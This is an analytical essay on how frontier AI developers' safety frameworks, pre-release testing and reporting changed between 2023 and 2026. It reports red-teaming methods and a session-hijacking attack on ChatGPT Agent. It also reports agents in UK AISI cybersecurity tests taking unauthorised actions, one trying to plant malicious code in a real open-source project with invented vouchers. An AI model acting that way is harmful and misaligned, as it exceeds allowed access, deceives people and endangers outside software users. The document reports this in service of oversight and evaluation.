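Anthropic had the most detailed rule in 2023, but in October 2024 it removed several features that had made the policy easy to check. The autonomy test, with its five sample tasks, had been the only threshold based on something outsiders could count. Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint" that led to more testing instead of stronger precautions, because it no longer thought that the abilities being tested justified level 3. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin and raised the longest interval between tests from three months to six.

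Anthropic made these changes because testing every three months had pushed staff to repeat evaluations when they could have been improving them, and because the science was too immature to support an exact margin. Instead of fixed tests, it required staff to argue that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold. This probably improved the assessments, but it also made them harder to check.

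Anthropic made two more changes shortly before the policy's first serious use. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It said that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk.

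Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on its level 3 precautions for the first time. Tests had suggested that the model might help novices to make biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for these precautions, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied them anyway. This is broadly how the 2023 policy was meant to work. Anthropic found a possible danger and had the precautions ready, so it did not need to pause. Awkwardly, though, it had made the security standard easier to meet just before having to meet it.

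Anthropic made the bigger change on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0. It stopped describing its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and divided its precautions into two groups. The first contains what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping the level 3 protections. The second contains stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry, including security that could resist theft by most states. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

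Anthropic argues mainly that the risk to society depends on every developer. If it paused while others carried on, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Firstpost quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". The company also pointed out that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

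A second argument concerns Anthropic's incentives. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain that reaching a high threshold would have meant very expensive precautions or even a pause. This gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached one. Under the new policy, it can report a high level of risk without having to stop, which should make honest reports more likely.

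In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic but list several drawbacks. A company that has promised to pause risks a scandal if it releases a dangerous model anyway. An actual pause would also show governments that the company took the danger seriously, and a published report is unlikely to have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without adding anything in return.

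How much Anthropic gave up in version 3.0 of its policy depends on how firm its earlier promise to pause was. The original policy let it loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments. The 2024 version had a broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its precautions if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote, and many people never realised that the pause was conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, nevertheless said its biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause.

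The footnote also makes the collective-action argument less convincing, because Anthropic already had permission to continue if careless competitors were catching up. In February 2026 it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it could have kept the promise and used the exception when it needed to. Williams and Freund reply that using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own model added little risk. That is true, but Anthropic can still make this argument under the new policy. It must now also acknowledge the total risk, and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when the argument plays a major part in a decision.

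Some promises to delay remain in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, but the conditions are narrow. Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and will stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if its own precautions are worse than its competitors' and every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Neither condition applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when people worried about AI would most like someone to slow down.

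The threshold for "highly capable" is also very high. It is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If the effective compute behind the best models would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean 81-fold growth. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that progress at a steady overall rate would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI tools. A model could be very useful to someone making a biological weapon without coming close to meeting either condition.

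Outside these cases Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing", a phrase it added in April 2026. It has also set public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, though it does not treat them as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that could match the combined efforts of all the participants in its public reward scheme at finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page records that it completed this in October 2026, almost three months early. This is a useful achievement, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

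The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul, where it promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. That promise made no exception for careless competitors. OpenAI and Google have a similar problem. They can reply that the Seoul commitments let them set their own thresholds, but a company that adjusts its requirements to suit its competitors has kept very little of the original promise.

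### Has any company stopped?

It is hard to find clear examples of a company halting training because a model crossed a threshold. There are better examples of companies delaying or restricting releases. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests. It then trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, found that even this version did not reach its High threshold, and published the model's weights in August. The delay was short, but OpenAI used its framework to decide on a release that it could not reverse.

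In the autumn of 2026, Google at first gave a more powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to prevent hackers from misusing it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Koray Kavukçuoğlu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". This fits Google's framework, which treats a small private release as less risky than a public one, and closely resembles the British government's advice to start small. But Google was restricting access to a finished model, which costs much less than abandoning a training run.

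The rules may still be useful even though no company has publicly paused under them. A company that prepares its precautions in time does not have to pause, as Anthropic showed with Claude Opus 4, and outsiders might not hear about a delay inside a company. But none of these companies is known to have accepted a large commercial loss because its own rule required it. The rules for halting development are the most likely to impose such a loss, and Anthropic has already withdrawn the best known of them.

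| Company | Said in October 2023 | Says now, or in the version dated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It was developing a policy; a joint board with Microsoft approved deployments above unpublished thresholds | No deployment at High without sufficient safeguards; halt development at Critical until it has specified safeguards; may adjust to competitors (2025). No deployment above acceptable risk (2026) |
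| Google DeepMind | It was exploring risk categories, to assign before training | No release until the remaining risk is acceptable, taking competitors' models into account; training may continue if the weights are secure enough (April 2026) |
| Anthropic | It would pause training if a model reached a level before the precautions were ready | It will delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards; otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause (July 2026) |
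| Microsoft | The joint board reviewed deployments; for development, see OpenAI's policy | It will pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk (February 2025) |
| Meta | No answer | It stops development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and it cannot reduce the risk; no release at the level below (February 2025) |
| Amazon | It compared its models with internet access alone, with no limit on added risk | No deployment above a critical threshold without appropriate safeguards (February 2025) |
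| Inflection | A model that failed internal evaluations could not launch | No framework in METR's comparison |

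## Testing models before release, and who was allowed to test them

The stopping rules depend on tests to detect the dangers that would trigger them. In 2023 the companies did most of this testing themselves and chose which results to publish. By 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had close access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms that neither company had offered in its 2023 response. But the companies gave this access voluntarily, and in September 2026 it turned out to depend also on the American government.

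### What the guide asked for

The UK Government wanted companies to test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, make a biological or chemical weapon, or manipulate people. It also wanted them to test for behaviour that neither the developer nor the user wanted, such as a model copying itself to other computers. The guide also covers bias and weak security.

The government asked companies to begin testing before a new model exists. A company can test its earlier models to predict how a model's dangerous abilities grow with its size, then test the new one at set points during training to check the prediction. Testing should be most thorough before release and continue afterwards, because a major update can make the old results obsolete. The government also asked companies to support work on better testing methods.

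The guide is most detailed on outside testers. They should be independent of the company and know the subject they are testing, such as biology or psychological harm. They need enough time, and probably more as models become more complex. They should be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further, because anyone who stole or downloaded it could do the same. They should also see a version without its safety measures, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to, and a user who gets around the refusal could get the instructions.

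The government also wanted testers to have related models of different sizes, which help forecast what the next model will do, and to be able to examine the filters and other software around a model. Finally, it wanted testers to be free to discuss their results, except for trade secrets and information that would be dangerous to spread.

If a tester could not guarantee good security, the company could protect the model's weights by keeping them on its own computers and letting the tester send requests to the model. That is sensible, but several of the terms also apply only "where possible", which is left to the company to judge.

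### What the companies had tested by October 2023

OpenAI gave the most informative answer because it reported what its testers had found, including unflattering results. Before it released GPT-4, outside specialists tested whether the model could help someone make or acquire nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. In some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone was not enough to enable someone to make or acquire such a weapon, but that it could find obscure public information and explain it to a non-expert.

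Outside security experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws if the code was short enough for the model to read at once, but it was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It could draft a realistic scam message when the testers supplied background on the target, but it struggled to list targets or use recent information. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious requests of this kind and expanded its monitoring.

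In preliminary experiments, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without help. Early versions failed, and ARC thought GPT-4 was unlikely to be able to do so. OpenAI did not say in its response how long ARC had or whether it could fine-tune the model, so readers cannot tell how thoroughly ARC was able to test it.

OpenAI also tested DALL-E 3, its image generator, for help with weapons and found minimal risk, citing the model's refusals as one reason. Refusals are a safeguard, so that part of the result does not show what the model could do without them.

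The same problem is more serious for an open-weight model such as Llama 2. Meta reported in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) that employees, contractors and outside firms had tried to get harmful answers from the model using tricks such as false premises, role play, misspellings and languages other than English. Meta had also tested whether Llama 2 could help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It said the findings "were marginal and were mitigated" but did not say what they were. If the mitigation was extra training, anyone who downloaded the model could undo it.

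Meta also submitted its model to a public event at the DEFCON hacking convention in August 2023, where more than 2,500 people attacked models from several companies. Meta had released Llama 2 in July, so the results came too late to affect the decision to release it. Once the weights were out, independent researchers could fine-tune Llama 2 as much as they liked, so in a sense Meta gave outsiders better access than any of its competitors did, but only after the release.

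Google DeepMind had less to report on dangerous abilities. Its tests of language models already on the market dealt mainly with harmful content and fairness. It had recently published a paper recommending that developers of frontier models test for extreme risks, but according to its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), it was still "scoping" tests for biological dangers, cyberattacks, persuasion and self-replication, which it thought might suit its future models.

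It did explain well why the tests are difficult. Abilities can increase quickly from one model to the next. A concept such as bias can be tested in many ways, and models differ in how much text they can handle, which makes comparisons unreliable. Some realistic tests would need a working biology laboratory or real customers, which raises practical and legal problems. A developer that aims for a good score may improve the score without making the model safer. Google DeepMind partly dealt with this last problem by having separate teams run tests that they did not share with the model's developers.

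Despite these difficulties, OpenAI's comparison with search engines shows that a company could learn something useful from a fairly crude test. Google DeepMind also used outside testers and was giving "structured access" to one of its leading models, but it did not name the model or say what the access included.

Microsoft wrote mostly about a product, Bing Chat, which used OpenAI's GPT-4. The two companies first tested the model together, and then Microsoft's staff tested the whole application in several rounds before a limited preview. Some testers acted as attackers while others used it like ordinary users, since a chatbot can do harm without anyone trying to misuse it. Microsoft measured how often the system produced harmful or unsupported answers, using partly automated tests that it updated each time the product changed. It also limited the number of exchanges in a conversation, because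 the chatbot tended to drift in long ones.

Microsoft explained well how to make a chatbot behave, but wrote almost nothing about weapons or self-replication, which it left to OpenAI. It promised that if it trained highly capable models itself, one or more independent experts would test them before release for dangers including those in biology and cybersecurity. This was one of the few firm promises about outside testing in the responses.

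Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* is surprisingly short, given the company's detailed rules for how to respond to test results. Anthropic reported that ARC had tested its models for dangerous abilities, that a Stanford University project called HELM had compared them with other models, and that a contractor had looked for misuse relevant to national security. It gave no results from these tests. It also called for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, to play a larger part in testing.

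Amazon said it linked every test of its Titan models to a particular risk and recorded who ran the test and how much of it was automated. It hired outside firms when its developers lacked the expertise. But the only result it gave was a general conclusion that Titan added no safety risk. Inflection had asked mental health professionals to check how its chatbot handled sensitive conversations, and had looked into biological dangers. It wrote in *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) that it was expanding this work to chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, but it gave no results either.

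All seven companies used outside testers or planned to, but none promised them, in its answer on testing, a minimum amount of time, the ability to fine-tune a model, a version without safeguards or the right to publish. The government was partly to blame, because its question, as Amazon reproduced it, was about what a company did to learn its models' abilities and potential for harm, and did not mention outside testers.

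### What the summit agreed

On the second day of the summit, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union discussed testing with nine AI developers, including all seven that had published policies. The resulting UK government document, *Safety Testing* (2023), is the source of the claim that companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, but its wording is much looser than the claim.

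The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on testing, and shared an "ambition" to put the outcomes of the session into practice. They agreed that developers are responsible for testing their own models. No company promised to hand over a model. The statement has no deadline, no minimum testing period and no provision for what should happen if a government finds a danger. Britain had the most concrete plan, which was to have its new institute ready in time to test the models due in 2024.

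The statement also left Britain in a weak position if another government objected. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluated models "developed within their countries", and planned to share the results, if it was safe, with countries where companies would deploy the models. But nearly all the most advanced models came from American companies, and even London-based Google DeepMind had an American owner. The statement preserved each government's responsibility to protect its own citizens, but it gave Britain no right to see models or test results.

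### From private tests to close access

Technical experts at the new institute had already been privately testing models from several developers, according to Anthropic's *Policy recap Q4 2023*, which also said Anthropic had never worked with a government on anything so technically sophisticated. Getting models before their release was harder. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called Anthropic's decision to let UK AISI test a new model before its June 2024 launch "a rare move". At that point, more than seven months after the summit, the institute was understood to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and apparently none from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon.

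OpenAI cooperated more later that year. The British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in late 2024.

In *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute asked for the ability to turn a model's safeguards on and off, access for fine-tuning, and enough time, all of which were in the 2023 guide. It also wanted regular technical discussions with the company's experts and the results of the company's internal tests, which the guide had said less about. An outsider with a few weeks to study a model will get much further if the people who built it explain how to bring out its abilities.

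By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were providing much of what the institute wanted. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers "helpful-only" models, which answer requests that the public version would refuse. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the new name of the American institute. Anthropic also gave the testers its list of known weaknesses and live scores from the filters that detect harmful requests. Testers can use these scores to see how close an attack came to succeeding and adjust it accordingly.

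The law firm Burges Salmon summarised what testers found with similar access to OpenAI's systems. UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a session and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration attack, which combined these flaws with a trick that misleads the AI itself, worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. These results are good evidence that outside testing is worthwhile, since OpenAI's many capable testers had missed these problems.

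| What the guide wanted outside testers to have | The companies' 2023 answers on testing | Later tests by governments |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | No promise | Companies often do not disclose how long testers had |
| The ability to fine-tune the model | No promise, though anyone could fine-tune Llama 2 after its release | UK AISI asked for it |
| A version without safety measures | No promise | Anthropic and OpenAI provided versions that do not refuse |
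| Access to the surrounding safeguards | No promise | Anthropic shared their design and live scores; OpenAI shared its safety monitor's reasoning |
| Freedom to publish | No promise, though OpenAI reported ARC's conclusions | UK AISI has published findings on both companies' models |

The time testers were given is the hardest of these to check. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collected what companies had disclosed and found that many had given no figure. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4, but did not say how long they could use the model. For GPT-4o, outside testing started about two and a half months before the May 2024 launch and continued after it until late June. Even a stated period can mislead, because a tester who receives a model a week before launch may not get a full week to work on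 it.

The companies still see outside testing as a supplement. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, wrote in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside testing can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because a company's own staff know its systems best. That argument holds for finding problems, but it is weaker as a reason to believe a company that says it has found none.

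### American control and Mythos 5.1

The United States moved towards its own system in 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argued that the government had created one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

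In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which companies and agencies could use new models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the government gave approvals. Companies may be legally free to refuse such requests, but refusing would be a considerable risk after what happened to Anthropic in June. The framework is also hard for outsiders to judge because the government was still withholding the details in November, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) shows.

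On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, and the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not been able to test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as the publicly released Fable 5.1, but with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. UK AISI could still use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but it no longer had access to the version without the public safeguards, and it could not test before launch, when its findings would be most useful.

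People disagreed about what the episode meant. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* gives reasons to treat it as an isolated decision. Only days earlier, UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. In April it had tested a preview of Mythos, which completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts and was the first model to do so. The Cabinet Office said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

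British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thought more models would be handled the same way, because the US government increasingly saw its country's lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, a model sent only to the American testers is examined less thoroughly.

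On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a British official confirmed the report, and an American official said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before Politico's report.

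The policy could explain why Britain got some models and not others. If American officials finished with GPT-6 Astra in time, OpenAI could have passed it on to Britain before the launch. If they had not finished with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic would have had to delay the release or leave Britain out. If this explanation is right, the White House wanted to go first and did not necessarily want to exclude anyone. But a delay that lasts past the release date prevents testing before release, just as a refusal does.

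Problems in earlier tests may also have made Anthropic more reluctant to share Mythos 5.1, though neither the company nor UK AISI has said so. In August, UK AISI reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests, 17 of which involved Mythos 5. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, describes how one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity tests while it tightened its controls.

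UK AISI had turned off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards and given the agents access to the internet. The 2023 guide had recommended testing without safeguards. It raised the concern that a tester might leak a model, but did not discuss whether the model might harm outsiders during the test. Testers still need versions without safeguards, but they now also need to keep those versions well contained.

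The White House soon reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The officials who suspected a broader policy were therefore right that one existed in September, though it did not last long in that form. Britain's access still depended on the US government, which could withdraw it again.

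Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law would not have settled this dispute, although it would have been stronger than the summit statement. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had one government demanding access to their models and another asking them to wait, and they might have launched later in Britain.

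### OpenAI's dismissals and METR

Outside testing also depends on what a company's employees feel able to say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Part of the dispute concerns their contact with METR, which tests models from several developers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 includes a report by METR.

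The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

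We cannot say who is right without knowing what the researchers told METR. A company has good reason to control some information, even when it goes to a trusted evaluator. But the three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If employees become afraid of telling an evaluator too much, the evaluator will learn less, whatever OpenAI intended. The 2023 guide suggested confidentiality agreements to protect what companies share with outside testers. Such an agreement can limit what METR repeats, but OpenAI's staff also need to know what they are allowed to tell METR.

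## What the companies report, and to whom

Few people will test a frontier model themselves, so most depend on what its developer publishes or tells a government. In 2023 the seven companies offered the public a fair amount of information about finished models, but none promised, in its answer on reporting, to tell a government about a model before or during training. California and the European Union have since made some reporting compulsory, though companies still decide whether to report some of the most sensitive discoveries.

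### The government's scheme

The UK Government distinguished general information, such as how a company assesses risks and who approves a release, from information about a particular model. It wanted companies to share the model-specific information at three points.

Before training, a company would tell the authorities what it planned to build, what data and how much computing power it would use, and which dangerous abilities it expected. It would also explain why the training run was safe enough to begin, using evidence from smaller models. During training, it would report test results, including any unexpected dangerous abilities. At release, it would give the government a full account and the public a shorter one, usually in a system card.

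The government wanted the release documents to describe the tests as well as the results. Companies would report how much time they had spent on testing, how independent the testers were, what access the testers had, and how dangerous the model was with and without its safeguards. Readers need these details to judge whether tests that found nothing were thorough or quick.

Governments would get the most information and the public the least. Other developers would get general lessons, outside evaluators would get whatever their work required, and users would be told the limits on safe use. This arrangement makes sense for dangerous abilities, because a security agency can use details of how to get weapons advice out of a model, but publishing them would be harmful.

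Companies would also report incidents and near-misses to governments. These would include any security breach and any case where an AI system, released or not, caused or nearly caused substantial harm. A report would identify the model, describe what happened and explain how the company could have avoided it.

The grid below shows what the companies offered in 2023. A dash means that the government asked for little or nothing there.

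| Information | Governments | Other developers | Evaluators | Users | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General methods for managing risk | Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in part | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, through the Frontier Model Forum | — | — | Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft |
| A model before training | None | — | — | — | — |
| A model during training | None | — | — | — | — |
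| A model at release | No separate report | The same four were planning a way to share dangerous findings | Access on no fixed terms | Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft | All seven, though Amazon's document was unfinished and Microsoft relied partly on OpenAI's |
| Incidents and near-misses | None | Amazon planned to share information about threats | — | — | None |

### The empty cells

Two companies came close to committing to report to governments. Microsoft supported a licensing system under which developers and regulators would share information about a model's risks. Inflection wanted "official government channels for model reporting" and intended to help design them. Neither company offered to report anything before such a system existed.

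Meta quoted the White House commitment to "work toward" sharing information with governments about dangerous abilities. That commitment has no deadline and does not specify what the companies would share. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* offers to tell governments what the company learned from a scheme in which developers warn each other about risks. This would inform a government about the scheme but not necessarily about the risks developers reported through it.

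The companies had a partial excuse, because the British government acknowledged that the right institutions were still under discussion, and a company cannot easily report to an office that does not yet exist. But the government had clearly asked about reporting to governments. In the question that Amazon reproduced, it listed governments first among those who need information about models, and in an earlier question it asked when a company would disclose a risk to them.

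On 30 October 2023, three days after Britain published the policies, President Biden signed an executive order that made such reports to the American government compulsory for companies training the largest models. They had to report their training plans, the results of adversarial tests and who held the model weights. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than developers were thought to have used for any existing model, so it had little effect at first. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

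### What the companies promised the public

Anthropic made the plainest promise in its one-paragraph *Model reporting and information sharing*, which commits the company to publishing model cards with "all future model releases". OpenAI listed four system cards it had already published, for GPT-4, GPT-4's ability to interpret images, and two versions of its image generator DALL-E. It had published the two most recent cards before releasing the products they covered. It described system cards as a key part of its accountability and said it published them for "new AI systems that we deploy".

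Google DeepMind had a good record, since its researchers had helped to develop the model card and it had published cards for models including PaLM and Gopher. It was less definite about the future, writing that what to share with which audience was still "an active discussion" and that companies might use different templates for internal and public cards. That is reasonable, but it also allows a company to keep the informative version internal.

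Microsoft gave the most thought to what different readers need. Someone using GPT-4 to research a medical procedure needs different warnings from someone captioning holiday photos, and a programmer building a product needs more information than either. Microsoft therefore used notices inside Bing Chat, longer explanations for customers, and a separate paper to address regulators' questions. It also promised an annual report on how it managed AI risks, and published the first in May 2024.

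Meta had published the most about a single model, releasing Llama 2 with a research paper, a model card, a guide for developers and a list of forbidden uses. Inflection kept a public list of its models' known problems and was setting up a process to publish safety documents with each new model.

Amazon said it was still preparing a document on the uses and limits of its Titan text models, which selected customers were already using in a "limited preview". It wanted to learn from those customers first, which would probably improve the document but meant they used the models without it. Releasing models before their documentation was ready later became an important problem.

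The government also asked how companies checked that their information was accurate and useful to readers. Microsoft had an internal standard for what to tell different groups, and Inflection periodically reviewed its safety page. In their answers on reporting, none of the seven companies described an outside check on whether their public documents were accurate.

### Late and missing system cards

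OpenAI was the first of the seven to wait a long time after a major launch before publishing a system card. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the card in August, nearly three months later. In February 2025 it launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, about three weeks before publishing its card. OpenAI released both products gradually and held back GPT-4o's new voice feature until shortly before the card appeared, but many people were already using GPT-4o by then.

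The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro attracted more attention. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that the launch announcement did not mention safety. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the missing model card as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

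Google replied that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google would publish a card when it made the model generally available. TechCrunch also found no card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available, so Google's explanation did not apply to that model.

Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that a detailed technical report will follow once the 2.5 series is generally available, and that a report on dangerous capabilities is "coming soon".

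Google published a longer report in late June. This was prompt by its own timetable, because it had declared the model generally available only on 17 June. But Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) says the report came months after the full release. Sixty British lawmakers had signed an open letter of complaint, and Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. The lawmakers had the better argument, because a model can harm someone as easily during a public preview as afterwards. It therefore makes sense to measure the delay from the first public release.

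Google DeepMind had not promised a date in its response to the British government. The delay is harder to reconcile with the White House commitments, in which Google had promised to publish reports on significant new models and their safety tests. Such a report does not help users much if a company can keep that promise by publishing it months after they start using the model.

OpenAI went further with GPT-4.1, which it released to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that none was coming because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, argued that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than OpenAI's o3 model and introduced no new ways of using AI. OpenAI also started a web page with safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

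Heidecke's argument is a fair reason for a short card, since a model weaker than one already on the market is unlikely to create a new catastrophic risk. But in 2023 OpenAI had written about new systems in general, not only its most capable ones, and a weaker model can still have worse safeguards. The web page partly filled the gap, although readers cannot tell from test scores how a company decided to release a model.

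Meta published a model card for Llama 4 in April 2025. Fortune found it about as brief as Google's, even though Llama 4, like Llama 2, was an open-weight model that Meta could not recall once it was released.

### From promises to duties

Some voluntary reporting now goes through international bodies, but it can lack detail. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, collects companies' accounts of how they follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in October 2023. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Anthropic directed readers to its website for answers to questions about how it defines risks, finds incidents and tests its systems. This avoids repetition but makes the answers harder to compare with other companies', and comparison is much of the reason for having a common form.

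The European Union and California created firmer duties. The EU's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025. A code of practice published a month earlier explains how developers can comply, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, but still has to obey the act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026.

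| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | The developer notifies the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations | No report on planned training |
| At release | A full safety report to the EU's AI Office; a public summary where necessary | A public report by the day of release |
| Incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
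| Dangers from internal use | Part of the risk assessment under the code | Regular summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services |

The two laws cover different parts of the reporting scheme that the British government proposed. The EU requires developers to tell a government about some models before they finish training them, which no company offered to do in 2023. California requires more disclosure to the public. Its largest developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. Neither law requires a company to send anything to the British government.

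SB 53 would also make some of the excuses from 2025 harder to use. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company can't exempt a model just because it has a better one. It also counts most releases to outside users as deployment, with an exception for access given primarily for development or evaluation. Google could argue that the exception covers an "experimental" model because its users are helping to evaluate it, but that would be hard to argue for a preview open to millions of people.

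Before the law passed, Anthropic told California's AI working group that it already published safety results with each major model and that many competitors had similar practices. That suggests the law required little new of careful companies. Its main effect is that they can no longer quietly stop publishing. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small amount for these companies, but an official finding that a company broke the law would probably embarrass it more than simply publishing late.

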